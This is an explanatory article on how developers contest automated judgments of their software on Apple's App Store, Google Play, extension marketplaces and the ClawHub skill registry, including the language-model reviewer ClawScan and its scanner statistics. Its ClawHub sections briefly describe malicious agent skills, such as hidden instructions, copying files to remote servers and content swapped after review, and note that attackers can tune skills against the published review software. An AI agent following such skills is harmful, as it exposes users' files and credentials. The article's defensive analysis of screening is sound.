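# Contesting automated judgments of software on app stores, extension marketplaces and AI skill registries

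## What does it mean to contest a platform's judgment of your software?

Most people get their software from a catalogue run by a company or project. A developer, who may be a large firm or one person, submits a product, and the catalogue's operator decides whether to list it and on what terms. On phones, the main catalogues are app stores, chiefly Apple's App Store and Google Play. Extension marketplaces such as the Chrome Web Store distribute small add-ons for browsers and code editors. Skill registries, the newest kind, are public catalogues from which users install agent skills. An agent skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent follows to do a task.

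The best-documented skill registry is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 listings there in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. A skill may contain hardly any code, yet an agent that follows it can run commands, read files and use passwords, so a registry has to judge written instructions as well as programs.

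Developers want to reach users, who want safe software but can seldom inspect it themselves. The platform writes the rules, applies them and usually hears the first complaint about its decisions. Regulators set some limits on this arrangement. In the European Union, for instance, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for many of their restrictions.

### The judgments a developer can face

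Platforms use different names for their sanctions, but most are one of four types: refusal before publication, a public warning label, removal, or account termination. Google's *Enforcement Process*, the company's guide to sanctions on Google Play, describes the consequences of most of them.

Platforms refuse products and updates during pre-publication review, the check they make before either goes live. A new app that fails this review has no users and earns nothing in that store. When Google refuses an update, the previous version stays available, the developer keeps the app's installs, statistics and ratings, and the refusal doesn't harm the account's standing. The effect is mostly delay, though if the update was meant to fix a fault, users still have the fault in the meantime.

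A warning label leaves the product available and tells users to be careful. In March 2026 Google Play began putting warnings on the listings of apps that drain the battery by keeping a phone awake too long. Yuan (2026) explained to developers in *Battery Technical Quality Enforcement is Here* that such apps may also drop out of the store's recommendations. ClawHub labels every skill. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the label can be "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", and "Malicious" means "do not install". A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account might carry "Review" and "Medium" even if nothing is wrong with it, and users in a hurry may confuse the two scales.

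Warnings on ClawHub are common. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner whose findings feed into ClawHub's audits, recommends against installing up to 45.8% of the skills in the study. The figure doesn't show how often the scanner is right. But at that rate, either users learn to ignore the warnings or many developers lose installs, including some who have done nothing wrong.

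Removal takes down a product that people already use. Google Play withdraws every version of the app and hides its listing until the developer submits a compliant update. In-app purchases may also stop working, so the developer can lose income from existing customers as well as new ones. A harsher form of removal, which Google calls suspension, also stops the developer from using that app's package and counts as a strike against the account.

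Account termination closes the developer's account and ends distribution of everything published under it, including products nobody found fault with. Google warns in its guidance on terminations that the developer also loses those apps' users, statistics and ratings. Google permanently suspends related accounts too, and closes any new account the developer opens without refunding the registration fee. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists the consequences of a ban on ClawHub as loss of publishing access, hidden content and revocation of tokens, the keys a developer's tools use to log in.

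A single rejection does not harm a Google Play account, but repeated rejections or removals can lead to a suspension, and several suspensions can lead to termination. If a developer accepts a mistaken rejection because complying is easier than arguing, that rejection may later count towards a suspension or termination.

### Contestability and its four parts

Such a developer needs what research on automated decisions calls contestability. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) describe it as the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions. They analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on proposed ethical principles for AI. The submissions came from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals, who disagreed on whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a means to fairness or accountability. They disagreed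 less about the practical steps. People need to know that a decision exists and that they can contest it. They need an explanation, so that they can judge whether a challenge is worthwhile, and then a route to a review that ends in a new decision or outcome.

For software distribution, contestability is the practical ability of an affected developer to learn the grounds of a judgment, dispute it and have it corrected. Those steps reduce to four parts:

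- notice, so that the developer knows what the platform has done and to which product
- reasons, meaning the rule and the facts on which the platform relied
- a way to answer, with room for evidence
- a reviewer able to change the outcome

All four have counterparts in administrative law, through which people challenge government decisions. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses the Australian system as a model. An Australian agency that decides against someone notifies them of the decision and tells them how to start a review. On request, it supplies a statement of reasons, which should contain its findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. A "merits review" can then replace the decision with a new one, whereas a court on judicial review can only examine whether the process was lawful and order the agency to decide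 again.

A developer who learns only that an extension breaks the malware policy knows the rule but not which file or behaviour broke it, though many people would count that as a reason. Administrative law offers a model for contesting such judgments, but platforms are mostly private companies, so a developer cannot simply claim the rights against them that a citizen has against an agency. Whether a developer has any such rights depends on statute and contract.

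Each part is weak without the others. For example, a developer who can appeal a judgment but isn't told the reasons for it doesn't know what to rebut. Teachers in Houston had this problem when their school district used a statistical system to rate them and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that the teachers had been denied due process because they lacked enough information to challenge the terminations.

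Giving developers reasons but no way to appeal creates a different problem. Suppose a store tells a developer that an extension sends data to an unknown server, but the server is the developer's own and is named in the extension's privacy policy. Without a way to submit that fact, the developer cannot get the decision changed, however clear the explanation. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) distinguishes explaining why a decision was made from contesting whether it was correct. He adds that a challenge can also fail if people receive a reason but no evidence with which to check it, if the forum they reach has no standards for deciding, or if they win but nothing is corrected.

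Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those already resolved, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it in 1 of 11. This is weak evidence that access caused the difference, because only 11 cases lacked it and one researcher did all the coding. Stewart himself thinks that selection almost certainly explains the association, since strong cases are more likely to get as far as obtaining evidence. All six suits against platforms failed even with full access, because American law shields platforms from that kind of liability.

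A platform can also offer an appeal that doesn't work in practice. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, and Lyons and her co-authors draw on West's results in both papers. Many of the 230 users who appealed got no instructions for doing so, or never got a reply. Another 245 did not appeal, some because they expected no response.

### Contesting a judgment or complying with it

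A developer who receives an adverse judgment can argue that it is wrong, or can change the product and submit it again. Researchers call the second option recourse. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write that a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as valid and looks for a way to get a different one, while a person contesting a decision starts from the possibility that it is an error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, make a similar distinction by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They define contestability more narrowly than Lyons and her co-authors do, as only the provision of enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. The broader definition is more useful for disputes with platforms,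 because a developer can have that information and still have nobody to send it to.

Platforms often direct developers towards recourse. When a scanner has marked a version of a skill as malicious, OpenClaw tells the publisher to download the scan results, fix the listing, raise the version number and upload again. This is sensible when the fault is real, and it may be the quickest way to get the product approved even after a false positive (a flag or rejection of a product that broke no rule). But after a false positive, the developer has to alter a sound product until the scanner accepts it.

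What would show that the judgment was wrong? Freiesleben and his co-authors work with loans and exam cheating, but their formal account carries over. Let *y* be 1 if an app breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. The platform cannot observe *y* directly. It has some recorded features of the app, *x̃*, from which its software estimates a probability of a violation, *p̂(x̃)*, and it blocks the app if

*p̂(x̃) > τ*

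where *τ* is a threshold that the platform chooses. Errors can enter in several places. The recorded features may be false, or the estimate may be poor. Even with true features and a perfect estimate of the probability, some innocent apps will land above the threshold, and a platform that sets *τ* low in order to catch more malware accepts more of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker by its own standards: wrong information about the case, facts the model left out that would overturn its conclusion, and conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models. A developer could provide the first kind by showing that the scanner read the wrong version of a file. The privacy policy in the extension example is the second kind. Conflicting predictions are harder to use. ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990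 skills they all covered, but Xiong and Zhang caution that scanners may inspect different features under different rules. A clean result from one scanner therefore does not refute a warning from another.

This account fits rules against malware better than some other rules. Apple, for example, requires apps to have "minimum functionality", and disputes over that rule are usually about what it means rather than about a hidden fact that a model could estimate. Freiesleben and his co-authors set aside disputes over the decision maker's norms, but developers cannot always do so.

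### What the software decides

The software in these systems may flag a product for a person to decide on, make a decision subject to human review, or decide alone.

Apple says its automated tools flag published apps for malware, changes in function after approval, and worrying complaints in user reviews. Human specialists then decide whether a flagged app breaks the rules and what to do about it. In its *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the EU in the first half of 2025, Apple says it takes no such action solely on the basis of automated tools. How much this protects developers depends on how independently the specialist judges the app. Several of the Australian submissions listed fatigue and complacency as weaknesses of human review, and a tired reviewer may simply confirm the flag.

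On Google Play, automated models remove some content and pass cases that need more context to trained staff. Google then emails the developer with instructions for an appeal. If a person hears the appeal, the software's decision is subject to human review, but if another program hears it, the software has in effect decided alone. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would simply repeat the original decision. The software also in effect decides alone when a developer never appeals, whatever the rules promise. Myers West reports 245 users who did not appeal, so this is not rare.

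The EU's public database of platform restrictions shows how far a decision was automated, but not whether a person can review it afterwards. Platforms submit each entry in the form set by the European Commission's *API and Schema*. The content can be an app, and the restriction can be a label, a removal or an account termination. One field shows whether software detected the content, and another shows whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. An entry marked "fully automated" may therefore describe software that decides alone or software whose decisions a person can undo.

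### What the totals leave out

Platforms automate these judgments partly because of the volume of submissions. Google (2026) says that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million "policy-violating" apps off Google Play and closed the accounts of over 80,000 developers it judged to be bad actors. TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps* points out that these totals were lower than in previous years. In its longer account of the year, Google presents the figures as a sign that its protections discourage bad actors. That may be so, but the totals would also have fallen if the filter had become looser, or if more developers had used the checks that Google now offers before submission, which catch common reasons for rejection.

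The totals also do not show how many blocks were mistaken. Google itself decides which apps are "policy-violating", so the totals include any honest apps that its reviewers or models misjudged. If one block in a hundred were wrong, 17,500 apps would be wrongly blocked in a year, but Google publishes no error rate alongside the totals, so the true number could be far smaller or larger. To estimate it, someone would have to judge a sample of blocked apps again without seeing the first verdict. Xiong and Zhang did this on a small scale for ClawHub, where two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a platform changes, cannot replace such a sample, because the developers who appeal are not a random selection of those whose products the platform blocked.

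## How do app stores and extension marketplaces check software, and what do they tell the developer?

Apple and Google both check every app and update before it goes live. Apple says a person looks at every submission to the App Store, while Google Play screens every submission with software and sends only those that seem to need human review to a person. A developer who disputes a first verdict on Google Play may therefore be disputing a decision that software made without human review.

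### Apple's App Store: a program and a person

A developer uploads the app, its description and its screenshots through App Store Connect, Apple's website for developers. If the app needs a login, the developer adds a demo account. If it depends on unusual equipment, Apple may need a video or the equipment itself. According to Apple's developer guide *App Review*, missing details can delay a review or lead to a rejection. Over 40% of unresolved issues come under one guideline, "App Completeness", which covers crashes, placeholder content and incomplete information. Many developers will want to fix such faults rather than dispute them.

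Submissions then go through both automated and human review "in every case", according to Apple's *Third Report on Risk Assessment and Risk Mitigation Measures* (2025). Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) says the automated systems look for malicious patterns, similarities between apps and suspicious changes in updates. Apple adds that these systems help reviewers "focus their expertise where it matters most", which suggests that some submissions get less attention than others. The human review could be anything from a full test of the app to a quick look at the automated results.

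In 2025 Apple evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions and rejected over 2 million of them (about 22%), including more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. It rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, more than 371,000 for copying, spam or misleading users, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Even if these groups don't overlap, they make up less than half of the rejections, and Apple doesn't break down the rest. The totals count submissions rather than products, so an app that fails three times before approval presumably counts as three rejections.

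Apple keeps checking apps after publication, and in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 that had changed their function after approval in order to commit fraud. It promises that software alone never removes a published app, but acknowledges in its EU report for the first half of 2025 that software can remove users' ratings and reviews without a human decision. Automated tools alone made the detections behind 7.1 million of the 17.7 million measures Apple took in those six months, but only 48,205 of the 17.7 million were app removals. Nearly all the others closed accounts, mostly under the terms for customers, or took down reviews.

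Apple attributes 37,406 of its measures in that period to a continuing cleanup of outdated apps. A specialist may well have approved each one, but such decisions are easy to make in bulk, and an outsider cannot tell how much individual consideration each received.

### Google Play: a person when the software asks for one

Google described its review process to the UK's competition regulator in *Play's existing practices and policies relating to app review* (2026). Automated systems, some using machine learning, first screen every app and update for possible violations. If they find one that requires human review, the submission goes to a trained reviewer, who can escalate difficult cases. A submission that raises no such concern can go live without human review.

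Google says it runs 10,000 safety checks on each app and update. Without a list of the checks, a developer cannot tell which one an app failed, or whether a check tests for malware or for a broken link. According to its enforcement guide, Google also considers the listing, the experience inside the app, any third-party code and the account's past violations. Developers are responsible for code they did not write, such as an advertising library that collects data without their knowledge. Because the account's history counts, Google might treat the same app differently if another developer submitted it.

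In 2025 Google added its latest generative AI models to its review process to help human reviewers find complex malicious patterns faster. This doesn't establish whether the models also draft verdicts or write the explanations that developers receive.

Google also uses the results of manual reviews to build training data for its models. This should make the models better at hard cases, provided the reviewers are right. If a reviewer misjudges an unusual but harmless kind of app and nobody gets the mistake corrected, the models may learn to repeat it.

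To show that the process is fair, Google says its reviewers have no business role at Google Play, the teams behind its own apps cannot influence decisions, and it applies no hidden criteria. But reviewers work from "detailed enforcement guidelines" supplied by Google's safety team. Google's statement links to its public policies but not to these guidelines, so a developer can read a rule without knowing how reviewers have been told to apply it in a borderline case.

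### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this is the companies' own description of what they do. Google also cites the UK regulator, which reported in 2022 that many developers thought Google's review was less onerous than Apple's and gave clearer reasons for rejection. The regulator's findings are outside evidence, but Google selected them, and they record developers' opinions rather than the accuracy of decisions.

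Google (2025) published Ernst & Young's audit of Google Play for June 2024 to May 2025, which the Digital Services Act required. Part of the audit covered statements of reasons, the notices in which EU law requires a platform to tell affected users what it restricted, on what facts and under which rule. The auditors inspected a sample statement and the configuration of the system that writes the statements. They concluded that the system generates the statements automatically and includes the required information clearly and specifically.

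So software writes the reasons even when a person has made the decision. The audit does not show that the reasons are correct, because an automatically generated statement can contain every required field and still describe a fault the app doesn't have. Ernst & Young also declined to give assurance on the design or operation of Google's algorithmic systems, and qualified its overall opinion because it found material non-compliance with some of the Act's other requirements.

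Apple does not publish accuracy figures for its tools. According to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*, Apple argued in its August 2026 report to the EU that error rates do not apply to its software because people make the decisions. This argument fails if reviewers tend to simply confirm what the software flags. Apple could help settle this by publishing how often reviewers disagree with the software.

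App stores must send their statements of reasons for individual decisions to the EU's public database of platform restrictions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Researchers can use the database to count restrictions or compare the rules cited, but they cannot use it to inspect an app and check whether it had the stated fault. Apple does not regard pre-publication review as content moderation, so a submission it refuses may not appear in the database.

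Mistaken approvals are much easier to find than mistaken rejections. *The App Store review process needs fixing* (Friedman, 2026) links to seven reports of scams or other dubious apps that Apple's reviewers approved, including an imitation of the password manager LastPass. Anyone could download that app and see what was wrong with it. An app that Apple wrongly rejects never appears in the store, so only its developer can draw attention to the mistake.

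### What a rejection notice contains

Google emails the developer about a rejection and also shows it in Play Console, its website for managing apps. In *App Status*, a developer posting as imbault reproduced one such notice in full, apparently from around 2024. The notice says the app violates Google's User Data policy because it uploads information about users' images without a "prominent disclosure". It gives the number of the affected version, explains where the disclosure must appear and offers model wording. It also links to a support team that promises an answer within two business days.

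A developer can work out from this notice what Google wants, but perhaps can't use it to show that Google is wrong. The notice doesn't identify the screen or code that uploads the images, the server that receives them, or the test that detected the upload. A developer who believes the app uploads nothing would have to search all of its code, including libraries written by other people. Even the version number confused imbault, who thought that version was long out of date. Another forum member suggested that it might still be active in a test release, and Google does tell developers in the notice to update test releases too.

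More recent Google notices can include a screenshot, which may be more useful than the written reason. *Your app is static and does not contain app-specific functionalities* (Bunk, 2026) explains one such case to customers of a service that turns websites into apps. Google's stated reason is that the app lacks functions of its own, but according to Bunk, the usual cause is that the customer's subscription to the service ran out during the review, so the reviewer saw only a message that the app was disabled. A developer relying on the written reason might redesign the whole app, when the screenshot shows that renewing the subscription would fix the problem.

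Some notices are less specific. In late 2025 a developer using the Unity game engine posted a Google warning under the title *Action Required*. The warning gave a version number and a deadline of 8 December, but described the fault only as "security vulnerabilities" and referred the developer to Unity's forum for full details. Google also cautions that a notice may not list every violation, so a developer can fix the stated fault, resubmit the app and have it rejected for another fault that was already there.

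Apple sends the developer a message explaining how the app violates its guidelines, and the developer can reply in the same thread and attach screenshots or documents, according to Apple's *Reply to App Review messages*. In some messages, Apple requests information rather than reporting a violation. In *No response to a Resolution Center reply* (2026), a developer describes a rejection in which Apple asked for seven specific items, including a recording made on a physical device.

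Other messages are less specific. In *Apple won't let me show my app*, the developer of the planning app Wiseday quotes a message from Apple saying that most of the screenshots did not show the app in use. It added general advice about what screenshots should contain, but the quoted passage does not identify which ones failed. The developer suspects that reviewers choose an issue from a menu and the system drafts the reply. That may be right, but how generic a message sounds doesn't show whether it was automated, since a person can paste a template and a language model can write something that sounds specific.

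If Apple's reviewers find problems in a bug-fix update, and those problems raise no legal or safety concern, the developer can ask Apple to approve the update now and let them fix the problems in the next one. Google's published descriptions of rejection include no similar option.

| What the developer learns | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A numbered guideline, such as 2.3.3 on accurate metadata | A named policy, such as User Data |
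| Evidence | An explanation of the violation; Apple's help pages mention no supporting evidence | A screenshot in the notices Bunk describes; none for the alleged upload in the text imbault posted |
| Location of the fault | Sometimes general, as in "the majority of the screenshots" | A version number, sometimes with a picture of the screen |
| Remedy | Advice on complying, or a list of items to supply; some faults can wait for the next update | Steps to follow, sometimes with model wording |
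| Use of automation | No disclosure in the passages that developers quote | No disclosure in the notice imbault posted |

The last row matters to a developer deciding how to respond. If a program misidentified what the app does, the best response may be simply to show what it does, but if a person understood the app and applied a rule strictly, the developer has to argue about the rule.

Extension marketplaces differ in whether and when a person reviews an extension. As of 2025, Mozilla's add-on site usually published an extension after it passed automated validation, and a human reviewer could examine and reject it later. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace scanned each new extension and update with several antivirus engines before listing it. Google's Chrome Web Store combined automated and manual review. Its rejection emails included a reference code, which the developer could look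 up in a public guide to violations and their common causes. The code narrowed the search to a type of fault, but did not necessarily identify the faulty line.

### Checks before submission

Google also tries to warn developers before they submit an app. Play Policy Insights shows policy warnings as developers type in Android Studio, Google's tool for writing Android apps. *Building a safer Android and Google Play, together* (Forsythe and Aquino, 2025), written by two Google directors, announced that the feature was available to everyone using Android Studio. The warnings initially focused on the parts of an app that request permissions or handle personal data, such as location or photos.

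A second set of checks runs in Play Console once the developer has prepared a release. These pre-review checks take at most 15 minutes and are usually much quicker, according to Google's *Detect app issues early with pre-review checks*. They look for problems such as missing declarations or high crash rates on certain devices, and in 2025 Google added checks for broken privacy-policy links and inaccurate data-safety forms. The developer must fix some problems before going further. For others, the developer can click "Proceed anyway" but may have to select a reason, such as "This issue is incorrect."

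Google admits that some of the warnings may be wrong, and it uses developers' answers to improve the checks. But an answer does not directly affect the review that follows, so a developer who correctly reports a false warning may still receive a rejection over the same point.

Google also runs uploaded apps automatically on devices in its laboratory, when it has capacity, to look for crashes, compatibility faults and slow performance, according to its *Use a pre-launch report to identify issues*. A separate Google product, Checks, tests apps against some of Google Play's policies. Google does not pass those results to the Google Play team, so a clean result is no defence if the store later finds a violation. Apple lets developers book a 30-minute video appointment to discuss the guidelines and ask what to expect.

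These tools can spare developers a good deal of trouble. A developer who learns of a broken link within 15 minutes, for example, can fix it before it leads to a rejection. But the tools can't replace reasons given after the review, because they cover only part of what the review covers. An app can pass all of Google's pre-review checks and still fail the review. If Google then rejects it as a copy of another game, the developer can't tell from the earlier results which game Google had in mind or what the two have in common.

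If a preview included every check, a malicious developer could keep adjusting an app until every warning disappeared, so stores have a fair reason to leave some checks out. They have less reason to be vague after a decision, when an honest developer needs to know which facts to rebut. A detailed explanation can still teach an attacker something, so a store may reasonably say more about a missing disclosure than about how it recognised malware.

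### Slower reviews in 2026

AI coding tools have made apps much easier to produce, and Apple now has far more of them to review. At its June conference, Apple put the number at over 1,000 apps an hour (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). By October it was reporting an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks, or about 2,250 an hour. That is more than double the 2025 average of about 175,000 a week, based on a total of 9.1 million for the year.

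The number of reviewers does not seem to have kept pace. In its mid-2025 EU report, Apple counted 596 people working on content moderation, and PPC Land gives 687 for mid-2026, a rise of about 15%. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure includes people who work on advertising and intellectual property disputes, the two counts may use different methods, and either may leave out some of the people who review apps before publication.

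Several small and mid-sized game studios told the trade outlet Mobilegamer.biz in October that Apple's reviews had lengthened from the expected 24 to 48 hours to several weeks in some cases (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). One studio had five apps that had waited more than a week, although Google Play had approved all five within 24 hours. Another complained of "seemingly automated rejections based on inaccurate conclusions" and said that reviewers had overlooked its test accounts and notes. The studios said that Google Play's review times had stayed mostly the same.

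The studios spoke anonymously to protect their relationships with Apple, so readers cannot check their submission records. Developers with a complaint are also more likely to contact a reporter than those without one. The studios' account has some public support from the *App Review* (2026) section of Apple's developer forum, where the maker of a named app reported in October that it had waited more than 13 days without reaching a reviewer. However, a mid-sized studio told Mobilegamer.biz that updates to its established game were taking no longer than before.

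Apple replied that reviews were taking 1.5 days on average, and only 14 hours when the update was minor, but conceded that some new apps take longer. An average that low can hide long waits. Apple's guide for developers states that 90% of submissions get a review in less than 24 hours. If both figures applied to the same weeks, simple arithmetic shows that the slowest tenth must have waited more than six days on average:

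*(1.5 − 0.9 × 1) ÷ 0.1 = 6*

At October's volume, a tenth of submissions would be 37,800 a week. The guide is undated and the two figures may measure different things, so this can't be used to estimate the actual delay. Still, it means the studios' accounts and Apple's averages could both be true, especially since Apple says it has put updates to existing apps ahead of new ones.

Google uses human reviewers selectively, which might explain why Google Play's reviews stayed fast, though nobody has tested this. The studios compared only waiting times, and faster review isn't necessarily more accurate.

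Slow review makes a mistaken rejection worse for a developer with a sound app. As Friedman points out, the developer can reply to Apple, resubmit or appeal, but each starts another wait of unknown length. Some of Apple's remedies for the backlog may make this worse. The company told Mobilegamer.biz that it had added safeguards against repeated submissions with the same unresolved issues. These should deter people who keep sending in faulty apps, but they may also catch a developer who resubmits an unchanged app because the first verdict was wrong. Apple also said that it had expanded its use of automation, but it didn't specify which parts of the review that affects or whether a person still looks at every submission.

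## How does a language model review an AI agent skill?

ClawHub is much more open than Google about what its AI models do in a review. OpenClaw, the project behind the registry, has published a language model's verdicts on 67,453 skills, the scanner results given to the model, and the software that runs the review.

### Why a skill is hard to judge

The core of a skill is a text file, SKILL.md, which describes what the skill is for and contains instructions for the agent. When a task seems to match the description, the agent loads the whole file and follows it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of the skills on ClawHub came with any other file, and about 10% came with code.

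Antivirus software is little help in reviewing a skill's instructions because it mostly recognises malicious programs. A sentence telling an agent to copy a folder of log files to a remote server isn't a program, and whether it is malicious depends on what the skill is for. A backup skill is supposed to copy files, but in a skill that claims only to summarise logs, the same instruction could be theft. OpenClaw is also concerned about skills written in good faith, such as one that directs the agent to a command-line tool that can wipe a company's live systems if the agent gets one option wrong.

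A reviewer therefore has to compare what a skill does with what its publisher tells users. Under OpenClaw's "coherence" test, a skill's name, summary, requested permissions and content should "line up with what users would reasonably expect". Powerful behaviour is acceptable if it is expected, disclosed and proportionate. These standards are sensible, but two careful people could disagree about whether one line near the end of SKILL.md is enough disclosure.

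A skill can depend on content that isn't in the skill itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill on ClawHub that gave financial advice based on a product list it downloaded from an outside website each time it was used. The publisher could change the recommendations, and the commission links in them, long after any review. ClawHub's language-model reviewer, ClawScan, reads a skill but doesn't run it, so it can find the instruction to download the list but can't check future versions of the list.

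### From upload to verdict

In May 2026 ClawScan worked from the results of three scanners.

VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines with reputation data on web addresses. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) describes how ClawHub uses VirusTotal to check skills. ClawHub computes the skill's SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the skill changes, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, ClawHub uploads the skill for a new scan. According to OpenClaw, the scan includes Code Insight, VirusTotal's AI feature for explaining what code does.

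ClawHub's own scanner, static analysis, searches a skill's text and code for risky patterns, such as passwords left in a file or downloads from untrusted sources. Its most common finding, reported in 1,428 skills, was code that runs system commands. A pattern search can locate such a command but can't determine whether users would want it.

Nvidia's SkillSpector runs fixed checks and has a language model read a skill's instructions and declared permissions. It produces a risk score from 0 to 100 and a list of findings, such as that the skill requests more access than it needs. OpenClaw treats these findings as advice, and they can't block a skill by themselves.

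ClawScan, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex, then judges the skill. It works in a temporary folder with a copy of the skill, the scanners' reports and the skill's metadata. It also considers who published the skill, where the files came from and moderation history. It returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, with a confidence level and a short summary. "Suspicious" means users should review the skill before trusting it, and the skill normally stays available with a warning. A "malicious" verdict blocks that version. Koc and colleagues describe the verdicts as automated decisions, although they mention one skill, with a VirusTotal detection and signs of hidden instructions, that stayed "suspicious" while it waited for a person to review it.

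OpenClaw has changed the scanners since then. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the first public release of the review software, included all three in June. By mid-July, OpenClaw had dropped VirusTotal from the configuration that it says matches ClawHub's own. The current documentation lists SkillSpector, Tencent's A.I.G scanner, and ClawScan's risk analysis. The figures from May therefore might not describe the verdicts publishers get now.

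ClawHub enforces one newer rule without a language model. Until Tencent fixes a related vulnerability, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because A.I.G can't inspect them. Python often creates these files automatically, so an honest publisher could easily include one by accident. Unlike many developers rejected by an app store, though, the publisher can look up the exact rule and comply by deleting the file.

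Publishers can also run the review software on their own computers, with the same prompt that ClawHub uses, before they upload a skill or after they receive a verdict. This goes further than Google's pre-review checks, but it helps attackers too. A local run presumably lacks ClawHub's moderation records, so a publisher might not be able to reproduce a verdict that depended on them.

### The verdicts on 67,453 skills

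Koc and colleagues took the latest public version of each skill on 31 May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and other OpenAI models the rest. ClawScan reported high confidence in 87.1% of cases. In the table, "positive" means that a scanner rated the skill suspicious or malicious.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal positive | Static analysis positive | SkillSpector positive | No scanner positive |
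|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

More than a third of skills carried a caution, and about one in 330 had a verdict of malicious. ClawScan probably judges submissions malicious more often than that, because the dataset covers only skills that were still public, and OpenClaw deletes some malicious skills and bans their publishers.

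ClawScan does more than add up the scanners' results. It judged 15,273 skills clean although at least one scanner had flagged them, and 5,383 suspicious or malicious although no scanner had. Together these make up 31% of the dataset. For example, one skill in OpenClaw's *clawhub security signals*, the public copy of the data, downloads files for 3D printing. All three scanners rated it clean, but ClawScan called it suspicious, with high confidence, because the skill unpacks the files without strong safety checks.

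Fifty of the 206 malicious verdicts (24.3%) were for skills that no scanner had flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute these verdicts to provenance, metadata and moderation history, though ClawScan can also find problems in the skill's contents. In either case, the publisher has no scanner warning to rebut and has to respond to the language model's reasoning.

The scanners' results also differed. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged just 468 skills.

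A simple count of matching results would make the scanners look much more consistent, because most skills give VirusTotal and static analysis nothing to flag. Those two gave the same result, positive or not, on 87.4% of skills. But each was positive on fewer than 8%, so they would have matched on 86.7% even if they had flagged skills at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)*

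Here *pₒ* is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For VirusTotal and static analysis, it is

*(0.8742 − 0.8670) ÷ (1 − 0.8670) ≈ 0.054*

The value is 0.045 for VirusTotal and SkillSpector, and 0.082 for static analysis and SkillSpector. All three are close to zero.

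Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of risk. That is probably right, but part of the disagreement arises because some scanners flag far more skills than others. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills and VirusTotal flagged 7.7%, so their kappa would have been only about 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. It actually flagged 63% of them. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. VirusTotal and static analysis provide better evidence of real divergence, because they flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434) but had only 586 in common.

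The most surprising result in the table is that SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of malicious skills, but 75.3% of suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues explain that malware usually sits in bundled code, which antivirus engines examine and SkillSpector may not. A simpler explanation may be that SkillSpector never examined most of the malicious skills. In their paper, Koc and colleagues wrote that 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector "issues", but in the copy on OpenClaw's website they wrote that these skills had no SkillSpector result at all. If the website's wording is correct, the 6.8% isn't evidence of what SkillSpector can detect.

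Some of VirusTotal's positives don't come from antivirus engines either. In one sample row, VirusTotal's status is "suspicious" for a skill that removes image backgrounds, although none of its 66 engines flagged the skill. The status may have come from Code Insight. If so, some of the evidence that Koc and colleagues treat as malware detection is an AI model's assessment, and the scanners differ less in method than their paper suggests.

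None of these figures measures how often ClawScan is wrong. The labels are ClawHub's own verdicts, so the study measures only disagreement among automated tools. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, say so and ask others not to treat the labels as the truth. People have independently confirmed that some of the skills are malicious, but the dataset leaves out those human labels. But OpenClaw wrote in the documentation for a July release of its review software that the paper had found a combination of scanners and a judge to work better than any single scanner. The paper didn't test that, and couldn't have without knowing which skills were malicious.

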